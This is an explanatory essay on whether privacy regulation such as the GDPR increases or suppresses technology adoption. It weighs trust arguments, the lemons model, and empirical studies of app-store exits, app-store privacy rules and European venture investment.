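# Does privacy and safety regulation increase or suppress technology adoption?

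## How regulation can raise or lower the use of a technology

Privacy and safety regulation limits what producers may do with people's data, or sets conditions that a product must meet before people can buy or use it. Lawmakers write these rules to protect people, but the rules also affect how many people use a technology, and economists and policymakers disagree about whether they raise or lower that number. Some argue that regulation lowers use because complying costs money, which makes some products no longer worth offering. Others argue that good rules raise use because people will not use products they do not trust.

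Both views shaped a dispute in Brussels in 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including its main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The member states' governments announced a common position on the package in a press release of 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for them, said the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In contrast, the technology strategist Robin Berjon had argued a month earlier, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, that good regulation is a precondition of competitiveness because businesses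 and citizens invest and transact to the extent that they find a market reliable.

People disagree partly because they measure different things. Adoption means actual use of a technology by people or firms. A count of the products on offer, or of the money invested in them, measures the supply response, meaning how producers react to a rule by entering, leaving, investing, raising prices or withholding products. A survey of trust measures the demand response, meaning how users become more or less willing to use a product or share data. Neither measure is enough to determine how use changes. A rule could remove half the apps in a store without changing use if nobody opened those apps, or make people feel safer without changing use if they were using the product anyway.

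### The trust-for-adoption argument

According to the trust-for-adoption argument, regulation makes people trust a technology, and this trust makes them use it more. The European Commission made this argument in its *Proposal for a General Data Protection Regulation* (2012): "Lack of trust makes consumers hesitate to buy online and adopt new services." Legislators kept the idea in the European Union's final *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). Recital 7, one of the numbered statements of purpose at the front of the law, ties strong enforcement to the trust that a digital economy needs to grow.

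Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. People hold back from using the technology because they do not trust it.
2. The rule makes the product safer, or its producer more accountable.
3. People notice the change and believe in it.
4. The gain in demand exceeds the loss in supply.

Whether a privacy rule can raise use by reassuring people depends partly on whether worry was holding them back. Surveys regularly find that people worry about their data, but *The Economics of Digital Privacy* (Goldfarb and Que, 2023) reviews research on the "privacy paradox", the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. In one experiment by Athey and colleagues, people who said they cared about privacy gave away their friends' email addresses in exchange for pizza. Chen and colleagues found that the users of Alipay, a Chinese payment platform, who had the strongest privacy concerns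 used its services more than others did and granted more permissions, perhaps because heavy use causes the concern. If worried people are already heavy users, a rule that reassures them has little room to increase their use.

Use of a technology can also rise because people feel better protected, even if they are no safer. Goldfarb and Que describe a study by Tucker of a change at Facebook that gave users a stronger sense of control over their personal data. Personalised advertisements became nearly twice as effective at attracting users afterwards, although the new controls did not directly affect how the advertisements used the data. The result partly supports the argument that trust increases adoption, since reassurance did change behaviour. But a rise in use after a new law, or the lack of one, does not prove whether the law protected people.

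*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models AI governance with evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread through a population. The model has three populations: users, AI developers and regulators. Users who do not trust the system do not adopt it and get nothing. Trustworthy development and user trust emerge when governments recognise and reward regulators who do their job well and the system is not too risky for users. They also emerge when users can base their trust on how effective the regulators are and enforcing the rules does not cost too much. In the model, then, having a regulator is not enough to produce trust; governments or users must also be able to tell good regulators from bad ones. This result is derived from assumptions and does not show how often real users can tell the difference.

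### The market for lemons

The economic case for the argument goes back to an article on used cars, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) Akerlof showed that when sellers know the quality of a product and buyers do not, a market can disappear even though every trade would benefit both sides.

In a dollar version of his example, owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, spread evenly. Buyers value any given car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every car should change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. Suppose that price is $1,000. Only owners whose cars are worth less than $1,000 to them will sell, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, and nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, owners who value their cars above that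 withdraw too. The average car on offer is then worth $375 to its owner and about $560 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer, so no car sells. If buyers could see quality, every car would sell, for an average gain of $500 a car.

If a regulator in this example enforces a ban on selling any car worth less than $1,000 to its owner, and buyers trust the ban, every remaining owner is willing to sell at $2,000. The average remaining car is worth $1,500 to its owner and $2,250 to a buyer, so buyers will pay that price and the whole upper half of the cars sells. The rule outlaws half the products but raises use from nothing to half of all cars, so counting the products a rule removes does not show its effect on adoption.

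By the same arithmetic, nothing sells if buyers do not believe in the ban, because they go on expecting the old average quality. If sellers must pay to prove a car's quality, the upper half still trades in full at a cost of up to $250 a car, assuming there are plenty of buyers. At $300 only 40% of all the original cars trade, at $400 only 20%, and at $500 none do, as before the ban. The benefit falls quickly above $250 because the cost of compliance reduces the gain from each sale, which is the gap between what buyers and sellers think the car is worth.

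Akerlof wrote that government intervention may raise everyone's welfare in some cases, but he also listed private institutions that do similar work, such as guarantees, brand names, chains of hotels or restaurants, and licences for doctors, lawyers and barbers. He noted that these institutions can turn into concentrations of power. A rule has less to add where a strong brand already reassures buyers. Brands work less well for privacy than for cars, because a car's owner learns its quality by driving it, while someone who uses an app may never find out where the data went and so cannot punish the brand.

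*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested the buyers' side of the lemons model with AI systems. Over ten rounds, participants either made a judgement themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or delegated it to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without information about quality, they used AI too little where bad systems were rare and too much where bad systems were common, which is not the collapse that the lemons model predicts. When participants could see each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they picked much better systems but did not use AI more often overall. Even when they could see both, they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. Information did little to increase AI use in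 this experiment, which counts against the assumption that hidden quality is the main thing holding users back. The pool of systems was fixed, so the study did not test whether sellers would leave the market.

### How a rule can lower use

Regulation can also lower adoption, mostly by reducing supply. The most direct cause is the cost of compliance, much of which stays the same whatever the firm's size. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Garrett Johnson, 2023), a review of the economic literature on the GDPR, cites a survey in which 74% of small and medium-sized organisations reported spending more than $100,000 on compliance. A bill of $100,000 comes to $10 a user for a service with 10,000 users, and to one cent a user for a service with 10 million. That cost may lead the small service to close or never open, but it has little effect on the large one.

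Rules can also cut revenue. Many websites depend on advertising, and Johnson reports research in which the price of an advertisement doubles when it comes with a cookie that identifies the user across different sites, so a site earns about half as much from showing the same advertisement to a visitor who refuses the cookie. A site that can no longer cover its costs may charge for access, shrink or shut down.

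Legal uncertainty is harder to measure. A firm can read a law carefully and still not know whether a regulator will accept what it does. In 2020, the EU's highest court struck down the arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. Firms kept sending data there on other legal grounds, and in May 2023 a regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for doing so. Investors may avoid a business whose central activity could turn out to be illegal, even if that is unlikely.

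Some producers comply with regulation by withholding the product. After the GDPR took effect, some websites blocked visitors from the EU, who could no longer use those sites even if they trusted the law.

The last mechanism works through demand, and the argument that regulation increases adoption by building trust tends to leave it out. A rule that requires firms to tell people about a risk also reminds them of it. Goldfarb and Que cite work by Adjerid and colleagues in which privacy reminders reduced the use of health information exchanges, the networks through which hospitals share patient records, unless the reminders were accompanied by subsidies for adoption. A consent notice both reassures and warns people, and we cannot determine from theory alone which effect is larger.

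### What the GDPR requires

EU legislators passed the GDPR in April 2016, but it applied and could be enforced only from 25 May 2018. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, including names, addresses, location data and online identifiers. People can see the data a firm holds on them, correct it, have it deleted, move it to another firm, and object to its use or to certain automated decisions. A firm needs one of six legal bases to do anything with personal data: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the firm's own "legitimate interests" where the person's rights do not outweigh them. An online shop can put a customer's address on a parcel without consent because it has a contract to deliver. If a firm relies on consent, the person must actively opt in, a pre-ticked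 box does not count, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

Firms must also keep data collection to a minimum, assess their riskier uses of data and report breaches to the regulator within 72 hours. National regulators can fine a firm up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious infringements, and up to half that for lesser ones. Some of these rules may soon change. The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would keep the definition of personal data but add provisions on training AI models with such data, White reports. As of 22 October 2026, the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position.

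Article 3 of the GDPR covers any firm, wherever it is, that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there, so a Canadian web shop that ships to France has to comply. The GDPR also has spillovers, which are effects on people, firms or countries that a rule does not formally cover. International firms often extend their European practices worldwide because it is cheaper to treat all customers alike. The Commission allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate (14 when Johnson wrote), which gives other governments a reason to pass similar laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this export of EU standards the "Brussels Effect". Johnson adds that foreign firms with European customers sometimes comply better than European firms do, possibly because the fines depend on global revenue.

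### How researchers measure the effect of a law

Use of a technology may already be rising or falling when a law takes effect, so comparing use before and after the law is not enough to isolate its effect. Most studies of the GDPR use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected control group from the change in the regulated group. For example, if an online service operates in two regions and only one passes a privacy law, the other can serve as the control group.

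| | Users before | Users after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the law | 100,000 | 80,000 | −20,000 |
| Region without it (control) | 100,000 | 90,000 | −10,000 |

The region with the law lost 20,000 users, but the control region lost 10,000 without it, so the law's estimated effect is −20,000 − (−10,000) = −10,000 users. A simple before-and-after comparison would give −20,000. The −10,000 estimate is right only if the two regions would have followed parallel trends without the law and the law did not affect the control region.

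Johnson describes three obstacles to using the method on the GDPR, and the first is that there is hardly a clean control group. The law took effect across the whole EU on the same day, so any other shock to Europe after May 2018 gets mixed into the estimate. The law also affected the countries that researchers would like to compare Europe with. If 4,000 of the 10,000 users lost in the table's control region left because the service applied the new rules everywhere, the underlying trend was a loss of only 6,000. The law then caused a loss of 14,000 users in the regulated region, and the estimate of 10,000 is too small. If the service had instead shifted its effort to the unregulated region and gained 4,000 users there, the true loss would be 6,000 and the estimate too large. To get around this problem, Johnson and colleagues compared websites with the same websites a year earlier, and others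 compared firms that depend heavily on data with firms that do not. The start date is also a problem, because some firms adapted between 2016 and 2018 and others well after the deadline.

Compliance with the GDPR and its enforcement have also been very uneven. In a 2018 survey, a majority of firms reported that they were not yet compliant when the deadline came. By September 2022 a public tracker listed 1,279 fines worth €2 billion, but most were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. Regulators repeatedly criticised online advertisers' consent practices but did not fine that industry until the end of 2020. Researchers therefore measure the effects of the GDPR as firms obeyed it, which can be very different from the GDPR as written. This limits the evidence on both sides of the dispute. A small measured cost may mean that compliance costs little, or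 that firms ignored the rules. If firms ignored them, their products did not become safer either, so the lack of a measured gain in trust is weak evidence of what a well-enforced law would do.

The third obstacle is specific to privacy law. The GDPR removes some of the data that researchers need to study it. If 100 of a website's 1,000 daily visitors refuse tracking after the law takes effect, the site's statistics show a 10% drop in visitors even though actual use has not changed. The remaining data are also unrepresentative, because people who agree to tracking differ from people who refuse it. Some researchers instead use company accounts, which contain no personal data, or panels of volunteers who have agreed to tracking, though these volunteers presumably care less about privacy than most people. Others use the remaining data to calculate how large or small the real change could be.

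Johnson finds that the literature largely, though not universally, documents harm to firms, and that far fewer studies look at consumers, which he attributes mostly to the difficulty of measurement. Investments and product launches leave public records, while trust and actual use mostly do not. This is part of the reason there is more evidence of lost supply than of gained demand.

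## GDPR and the number of apps on Google Play

App stores are convenient for measuring how the GDPR affected the supply of apps, because anyone can see which ones are available and when they disappear. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the Android app store, from July 2016 to October 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by nearly half. They also estimated that users would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps. Kesler's website still lists the study as a working paper, with no journal version.

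### How the authors counted apps

Google doesn't publish a full list of the apps on Google Play, so the authors started from an incomplete list on an Android website and looked up each app in the store. They added the similar apps that Google suggested alongside each result, and repeated the process until the only suggestions not already on the list were new apps. From then on, they looked up every app once a quarter and recorded whether it was still there, how many ratings users had given it, and roughly how many times people had installed it.

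The study has no data on how often people opened an app. It measures usage by the number of new ratings an app receives, which closely tracks installations. This is closer to adoption than a count of products, but it misses people who use an old app every day and never rate it.

The method also detects many new apps late. It found 44% of apps in the quarter of their release, another 26% in the next quarter, and 89% within the first four. Since the data stop five quarters after the law took effect, the newest apps had little time to be detected. If developers had released 100 apps every quarter, the data would show 44 for the last quarter and 70 for the quarter before it, so entry would appear to fall even though it hadn't. To avoid this, the authors compared each quarter's new apps after the same waiting time, for example counting only those detected within one quarter of release. Entry still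 fell by 47.2% after the GDPR.

The total number of apps rose from 2.1 million in mid-2016 to 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by almost a million, or 32%, by the end of 2018. AppBrain, which tracks the store independently, recorded a fall of 31%. About 100,000 apps had been leaving each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. However, the apps that left around that time together had on average only 3.3% of the market, so little use was lost.

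In October 2019 the authors also surveyed German app developers and received about 650 usable answers. About one in seven (13.7%) had removed an app because of the new requirements, and about one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The paper's appendix describes the removals as temporary, while 6.5% of developers had deleted an app for good. These answers are the most direct evidence that the law caused some of the losses, but the percentages are far smaller than the loss of a third of the store. Developers who had quit were less likely to answer, which could explain part of the gap. More than 80% of respondents saw no change in demand for their apps, so if the GDPR made users more trusting, few of these developers noticed higher demand.

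### Why lost entry matters more than exit

A developer who already has an app on the store knows what it earns. When the GDPR takes effect, the developer compares that revenue with the cost of compliance and withdraws the app if the revenue is too small. The withdrawn apps are therefore the ones few people use.

Developers must estimate an app's revenue before building it. In the model, this estimate equals the app's actual revenue plus a random error, and the developer builds the app if the estimate exceeds the development cost. The GDPR raises that cost and lowers expected revenue, so developers drop the ideas that look weakest. Users lose little if the estimates are accurate, because the dropped ideas really were weak, but if the estimates are poor, some of those ideas would have become popular.

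Before the GDPR, about 20 of every 100 new apps reached 10,000 installations within four quarters, and about 5 reached 100,000. The table applies the study's percentages to 100 such apps.

| | New apps | Reach 10,000 installations | Reach 100,000 installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the GDPR | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| After, if developers could predict success perfectly | 53 | 20 | 5 |
| After, if they could not predict it at all | 53 | 10.6 | 2.6 |
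| After, as estimated | 53 | 11.3 | 3.0 |

The estimates are close to what we would expect if nobody could predict which apps will succeed. The paper tests this more formally by comparing the percentage fall in entry with the percentage fall in the usage of new apps. If success were perfectly predictable, usage would fall much less than entry, because only unpopular apps would be missing. If success were completely unpredictable, both would fall by the same percentage. Entry fell by 47.2% and usage by 45.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

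The 45.3% fall in usage of new apps is relative to the number of Android users, which was growing. Without that adjustment, usage fell by 32.4%. Adjusting is reasonable, since new apps had more potential users each year, but the result depends on it. The installation figures also suggest some predictability, because the number of apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40.0%, not 47.2%. The test cannot identify why entry fell. If developers had lost interest in apps for reasons unrelated to the GDPR, x and y could still have been equal.

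### The long-run estimate

The authors estimated that losing the missing apps would cut consumer surplus, the value that users get beyond what they pay, by 32%, from $45.0 billion to $30.6 billion a quarter. They simulated the loss by removing 47.2% of the apps on offer in the second quarter of 2017 at random, and averaged the results over 500 random draws. The size of the loss depends on how easily people replace one app with another. Their demand model expresses this as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that any app would do as well as any other. They estimated it at 0.361 from the way each app's share of users changed as the number of apps rose and fell.

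Total usage, measured in new ratings, fell by 30.6%. This is less than the 47% fall in the number of apps because people in the model switch to the apps that remain, which raises the average app from 222 new ratings a quarter to 292.

Both figures are therefore predictions for a store in which every app comes from the smaller post-GDPR cohorts. Reaching that point takes years, since the average app in the sample was 6.5 quarters old and a tenth were 15 quarters or older. Entry was still low in 2020, when AppBrain recorded only about 60,000 new apps a quarter. But researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out in a critical response to the study that actual downloads from the store rose by about 16% between the last quarter of 2017 and the last quarter of 2018. This does not refute the long-run estimate, because the number of Android users was growing anyway, though it does show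 that downloads did not fall that year despite the loss of a million apps.

The estimated loss also depends on the model's assumptions. If apps replace one another more easily (0.75 on the same scale), consumer surplus falls by only about 13%. If developers can predict success slightly, with a 12% correlation between their guesses and the results, the loss is 17.5%. Slight predictability fits the installation figures better than complete unpredictability does, so 17.5% is at least as reasonable a main estimate as the 32% in the abstract.

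### Privacy benefits outside the estimate

The model assumes the remaining apps stayed the same after the GDPR, but they became somewhat less intrusive. The share of new apps that asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to location or contacts, fell from about 50% to 44%. Weighted by usage, the share fell from 57% to 47%. Part of this decline continued an earlier trend. The estimated fall in a regression is 6.5 percentage points, or 2.3 points after accounting for the trend.

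The researchers tried to estimate what users would pay for apps that ask for fewer permissions and found that, if anything, apps that ask for more permissions attract more users. This is weak evidence that people do not care about privacy, because permissions can also make an app more useful, as location access does for a map. The researchers therefore used values from two other studies, which put the cost to a user of each sensitive permission at between $0.25 and $2.50 a year. With 45 apps per person and 0.1 fewer permissions per app, the gain is worth between $1.13 and $11.25 a year, compared with a loss of $28.74 from having fewer apps.

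The comparison is weaker than it looks. The $28.74 depends on an estimate of how users respond to prices, and most apps are free. The authors write that they therefore lack confidence in the dollar value and prefer the percentage. If their smaller estimate of the loss, 17.5%, is right, the $28.74 falls to about $16, before accounting for any doubt about prices. Counting permissions also leaves out most of what the GDPR requires, and permissions are an imperfect guide to what apps do. Kesler, Skiera and colleagues (2024) compared what 852 apps disclosed about sharing device identifiers for advertising with what the apps did, and found that about 40% did not comply.

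Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that the law may protect people in ways they do not notice, which consumer surplus cannot capture. Waldfogel, a co-author, said in a Technology Policy Institute interview, *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022), that the study shows a cost but does not settle whether the GDPR is bad. He added that if users had moved in large numbers to the more private apps, it would have shown that they valued privacy, but that the data do not show this.

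### Did the GDPR cause the fall?

The study compares the store before and after the law, with no control group, because the authors looked for one and found none. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by developers in the EU left the store. In six non-EU countries (Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan), the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The authors interpret the similar rates as a spillover from the GDPR, but a cause unrelated to Europe would produce the same result. The Oxford researchers note that Europe accounted for less than 18% of revenue on Google Play. A developer who earned most of an app's money elsewhere could have withdrawn it only from Europe, but the apps that left the German version of the store also left the versions for non-European countries.

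The study has no control group, so its evidence that the GDPR drove apps out is based on which apps left. Of the apps that asked for a sensitive permission, 29.7% left within one quarter, compared with 15.6% of those that asked for none. Apps that had not been updated were also more likely to leave. Both patterns are consistent with an effect of the GDPR, but they are equally consistent with a clean-up by Google. Google was also acting against apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, and a store clearing out old apps would remove neglected ones first.

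The Oxford researchers argue that such a clean-up explains most of the exits. According to AppBrain's daily counts, 116,654 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, about eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, and roughly another 500,000 were gone by the end of April. The total then held steady until 19 May, when it began to fall again, dropping by about 750,000 more by October. Nearly half of the decline therefore came before the law applied. "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" has trouble explaining these early exits, because its theory predicts that existing apps leave when the law takes effect, not earlier. Its quarterly data cannot show this timing, because April and June fall in the same quarter.

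It is less clear what Google did in those weeks. Janßen and colleagues knew of its earlier campaign against apps without privacy policies, which had a March 2017 deadline, and of its removal of more than 700,000 apps that year, but judged these too early to matter. The Oxford response points instead to a December 2017 rule that apps must support a recent version of Android. PhoneArena's *Google is giving app developers a heads up about several new changes* reported that the rule applied to new apps from August 2018 and to updates from November 2018. It might therefore have lowered entry in the second half of 2018, but it came too late to explain the spike in March. Waldfogel accepted in the interview that some of the earlier exits came from Google's own clean-up, but only Google's removal records could show how many.

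Apple's App Store offers a partial check on the GDPR explanation, since the GDPR applied there too and Google's clean-up did not. The number of apps on it stayed level through the first half of 2018, then fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million in the third quarter, continuing a decline that had begun in 2016 rather than suddenly dropping by a third. The critics take this as evidence against the GDPR explanation, but they also describe a difference between the stores that partly undercuts the comparison. Apple charges developers $99 every year, while Google charges $25 once, so abandoned apps had been leaving Apple's store but had piled up in Google's for ten years. A new legal cost would naturally remove more apps from the store that had more worthless ones.

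Entry, by contrast, fell on both stores. Developers released about 200,000 apps a quarter on each until the middle of 2017, and the figure had halved on each by late 2018. Janßen and colleagues infer that the GDPR caused the fall, not something Google did. The fall on both stores rules out Google's policies as the whole explanation, but not causes common to the whole industry, such as a market that was filling up after years of growth. The timing also casts doubt on the GDPR as the cause. Entry was already falling before the law took effect, which Janßen and colleagues explain by developers looking ahead. Yet they found almost no mentions of the GDPR on developer forums until the beginning of 2018, so developers probably did not hold back apps because of it in 2017.

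The 47.2% is therefore the whole fall in entry around the time of the GDPR, and the law caused an unknown part of it. Some developers said in the survey that they had held back an app, so that part is greater than zero.

### Two privacy rules set by the app stores

App stores also make their own privacy rules, which are easier to study because they apply to one store or one type of app and leave the rest as a control group. On 26 April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking users for targeted advertising. Previously, apps could track users unless they opted out. Advertising companies predicted that the change would seriously harm the supply of apps. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023, revised June 2026) tested this prediction by comparing Apple's store with Google Play over the 18 months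 surrounding the change.

Cheyre and colleagues found that the number of apps dipped and quickly recovered. In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference in March 2026, they estimated that entry on Apple's store was about 16% lower than it would otherwise have been, averaged over the months after the change. Most of this came from a sharp drop at the start, and entry recovered within weeks. Exits were about 7% higher, and the chance that a developer updated an app in a given month fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of 6.8%. Some developers replaced advertising software with payment software, though the shift was small. Existing apps received slightly fewer new ratings, while apps released after the change received more in their first month than earlier apps had. If ratings reflect demand, the prompt did not drive users away or bring in many new ones.

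The estimated harm is too large if some developers moved their efforts from Apple's store to Google Play, the control group. Cheyre and colleagues also could not see developers' profits, and some advertisers may have found other ways to track people.

Apple's prompt and the GDPR both reduce advertising revenue by requiring consent to tracking, but Apple's prompt does not make developers hire data protection officers or expose them to large fines. If lost advertising revenue were the main reason for the fall in entry after the GDPR, Apple's prompt should have caused a lasting fall too. The GDPR's effect on entry, whatever its size, therefore probably came more from compliance costs and legal risk than from lost advertising revenue. But Apple's prompt came in 2021, three years after the GDPR, and the developers who depended most on tracking may already have left.

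A stricter rule, which Google announced in May 2019 and applied from September, did more damage. It banned targeted advertising in apps for children under 13. In *Ban Targeted Advertising?*, Kircher and Foerderer (2024) matched 2,917 games rated suitable from age 10, which the ban covered, with 2,917 similar games rated from age 13, which it did not, and followed them until March 2020. The ban cut a covered game's monthly chance of getting an update with new features by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 4.8%, a relative fall of 16.7%. With other control groups, including games on Apple's store, the relative fall ranged from 10.4% to 33.3%. By the end of the period, the covered games were 10.9% more likely to have left the store.

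The largest effect was on new games. Developers with at least one covered game became 36.3% less likely than other developers to release a new game in a given month. This estimate comes from only 198 developers in each group. Kircher and Foerderer apply it to all 54,038 developers of children's games on the store and estimate a loss of 65,712 games a year. That total is likely too high, because they had dropped abandoned and barely rated games from their sample, so the developers in it were probably more active than most.

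Developers also released more feature updates for games the ban did not cover and fewer for those it did. Some of the measured loss is therefore a shift from children's games to games for teenagers. As the fixed-cost argument would predict, the ban hurt young firms and firms with only children's games the most, and their feature updates fell by about a third. Children have little money to spend in apps, so developers of children's games could not easily replace advertising with payments the way some of Apple's developers did.

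Feature updates rose after the ban for the most popular tenth of games, perhaps because they faced less competition. Since these games have most of the players, children may have kept playing as much as before, with better versions of the games they already liked. Kircher and Foerderer measured what developers released, not how much children played.

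## GDPR and venture investment in European technology firms

If the GDPR made young technology firms look more expensive or riskier, venture investors may have turned some of them down before they released a product. Those losses would not appear in a count of apps that left a store. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman have compared venture deals in Europe and the United States in a series of papers since 2018. They consistently find that European technology firms fell behind US firms in venture investment after the law took effect, but the size of the gap has changed from version to version.

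### The first estimate

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares weekly venture deals in 24 EU member states with those in US states, which serve as the control group. It uses 21,726 funding rounds, each counted as one deal, from July 2017 to September 2018 in Crunchbase, a database of technology firms. The two regions followed similar trends until about May 2018. After the GDPR took effect, the EU had 17.6% fewer deals than expected from the US trend, and the average deal raised 39.6% less money.

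These estimates use only four months of data after the law took effect, and they vary with the choice of data and model. Leaving out May 2018, when platforms such as Google and Facebook were announcing new rules for developers, gives a 22.8% fall in deals. Replacing the count model with an ordinary regression on logarithms gives a 9.1% fall. The estimated loss of investment is even less certain because a few huge deals dominate the totals. The average European deal was worth about $22 million, but half of the deals raised less than $1.42 million. The estimated loss for each state and industry group was $13.9 million a week, but only $3.4 million when the largest weekly totals were capped at $175 million.

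*Venture Capital Invested in EU Technology Firms Has Fallen* (2018), a commentary from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts the fall at more than 50%. Multiplying the estimates for the number and size of deals gives that figure, since 82.4% of the deals at 60.4% of the size leaves about half the money. But the 39.6% fall in size describes a typical deal, while the total depends on the few largest ones. Jia and colleagues estimated the total directly with a regression on logarithms and found a fall of 26.5%. All these figures are relative to the US, so they don't by themselves show that European investment fell.

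### Why the estimate rose to 26%

The revised study, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, appeared in *Marketing Science* in 2021. Its new main estimate is 26.1% fewer deals a month, according to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021).

| | 2018 working paper | 2021 article |
|---|---|---|
| Source of deals | Crunchbase | Crunchbase and VentureXpert |
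| Period | July 2017 to September 2018 | January 2014 to April 2019 |
| Months after the GDPR took effect | 4 | 11 |
| Control group | US | US and, separately, the rest of the world |
| Fall in number of deals | 17.6% | 26.1% |

The earlier starting point probably accounts for part of the increase in the estimated effect. The 2018 paper compared deals after May 2018 with deals in the ten months before, a period that began more than a year after the law passed. If some investors had already pulled back by then, the paper's baseline was too low and it understated the fall. For example, if European deals, measured against American ones, fell from 100 to 95 after the law passed and to 74 after it took effect, the fall would be 22% measured from 95 and 26% measured from 100.

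The second database also changed the mix of deals, because Crunchbase holds many small early investments and VentureXpert holds more conventional venture capital. The extra months after May 2018 probably do not explain the increase, since the effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

The longer period let the authors test the law's passage in 2016 separately from its start in 2018, and the passage had a much smaller effect than the start. INFORMS reports that deals with consumer-facing firms fell after the passage, but deals with firms that sell to businesses fell only from May 2018. Investors could read the whole law in 2016, but Jia and colleagues suggest that they did not grasp its real cost until enforcement was close. Many start-ups depend on large platforms, which announced how they would comply only weeks before the deadline.

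### Which firms lost most

The 2021 article found larger declines for data-dependent firms (about 31% fewer deals) than for European firms as a whole, and larger declines for consumer-facing firms than for business-facing ones. Early-stage deals fell by 34%, and deals with firms up to three years old fell by 30.3%. This is roughly what we would expect if the GDPR caused the fall, because these firms handle the most personal data or have the least money for lawyers.

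However, the difference between 31% and 26% is small, so firms that depend less on data must have lost a good deal too. That could be because the GDPR covers almost every firm with customers, or because something else was holding back European investment at the same time. Brexit is an obvious candidate. The study counted Britain as part of the EU, and Britain was negotiating its departure in 2018, so any deals lost to Brexit would look like deals lost to the GDPR.

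The evidence on firm age is also mixed. Young firms lost deals in every version of the analysis, but they did not always lose the most. In the 2018 paper, deals fell most among firms at least nine years old (29.5%), compared with 19.0% for the youngest firms, and did not change significantly for firms in between. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) summarises a companion study of firms raising money for the first time, which found a fall of 17.8%.

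### Why American investors pulled back further

An early draft of the companion study, Jia, Jin and Wagman's *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (2019), found that investment fell more when the firm and its lead investor were not in the same state or union. (The lead investor usually puts in the most money and does most of the checking.) In the 2021 summary, deals with investors from outside the EU fell by 22.2%, those with investors from other EU countries by 15.8%, and those with investors from the firm's own country by 12.1%.

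Distant investors pulled back more than local ones, which suggests that GDPR reduced investment partly by creating uncertainty. A start-up in Berlin faces the same compliance costs whether its investor is in Munich or Boston, so those costs alone should have led investors everywhere to pull back by similar amounts. But a local investor has a better idea of what the national regulator will tolerate. Jia and colleagues also suggest that local investors may have stayed because they had worse alternatives than American investors did.

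In a later version of the study, Jia, Jin and colleagues (June 2025) focused on investment between the EU and the US. They found that rounds in Europe led by US investors fell by 20.6% after GDPR took effect, compared with 13.0% for rounds led by EU investors. The law's passage in 2016 had no significant effect. They estimated the lost inflow from rounds with US investors at about $1.58 billion a year. Rounds led by US investors fell by about 25% among data-related firms and about 14% among other firms. Rounds led by EU investors fell by about 14% and 9%, respectively.

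Some American investors stayed but took a smaller role, joining rounds that a European investor led. Rounds with both EU and US investors became more common, but the size of the increase is unclear. The June 2025 version reports a rise of 37% in one passage and 37 percentage points in another, while the regression behind both figures implies a rise of only around eight percentage points, from a base of about 36% of deals.

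The newest version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), has a better design, a triple difference that also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that do not. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European industries equally, as Brexit might have. The estimate is a 19.2% relative fall in rounds with US investors but no EU ones in the data-heavy European industries. Established US investors were also less likely to lead a group of investors or to invest alone, and the distance between firms and their lead investors shrank.

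This is the most convincing estimate in the series, though it is narrower than the 26% figure, covering only one kind of deal. It likely understates the effect on those deals because the GDPR also applies to the comparison industries.

### Money that moves to the control group

When an American investor rejects a firm in Paris and funds one in Texas, the estimate counts that decision twice, as a loss for Europe and a gain for the US. The paper noted this problem in 2018, and its June 2025 version contains signs of it. After the GDPR took effect, rounds funded only by US investors became more common in the US and less common in Europe.

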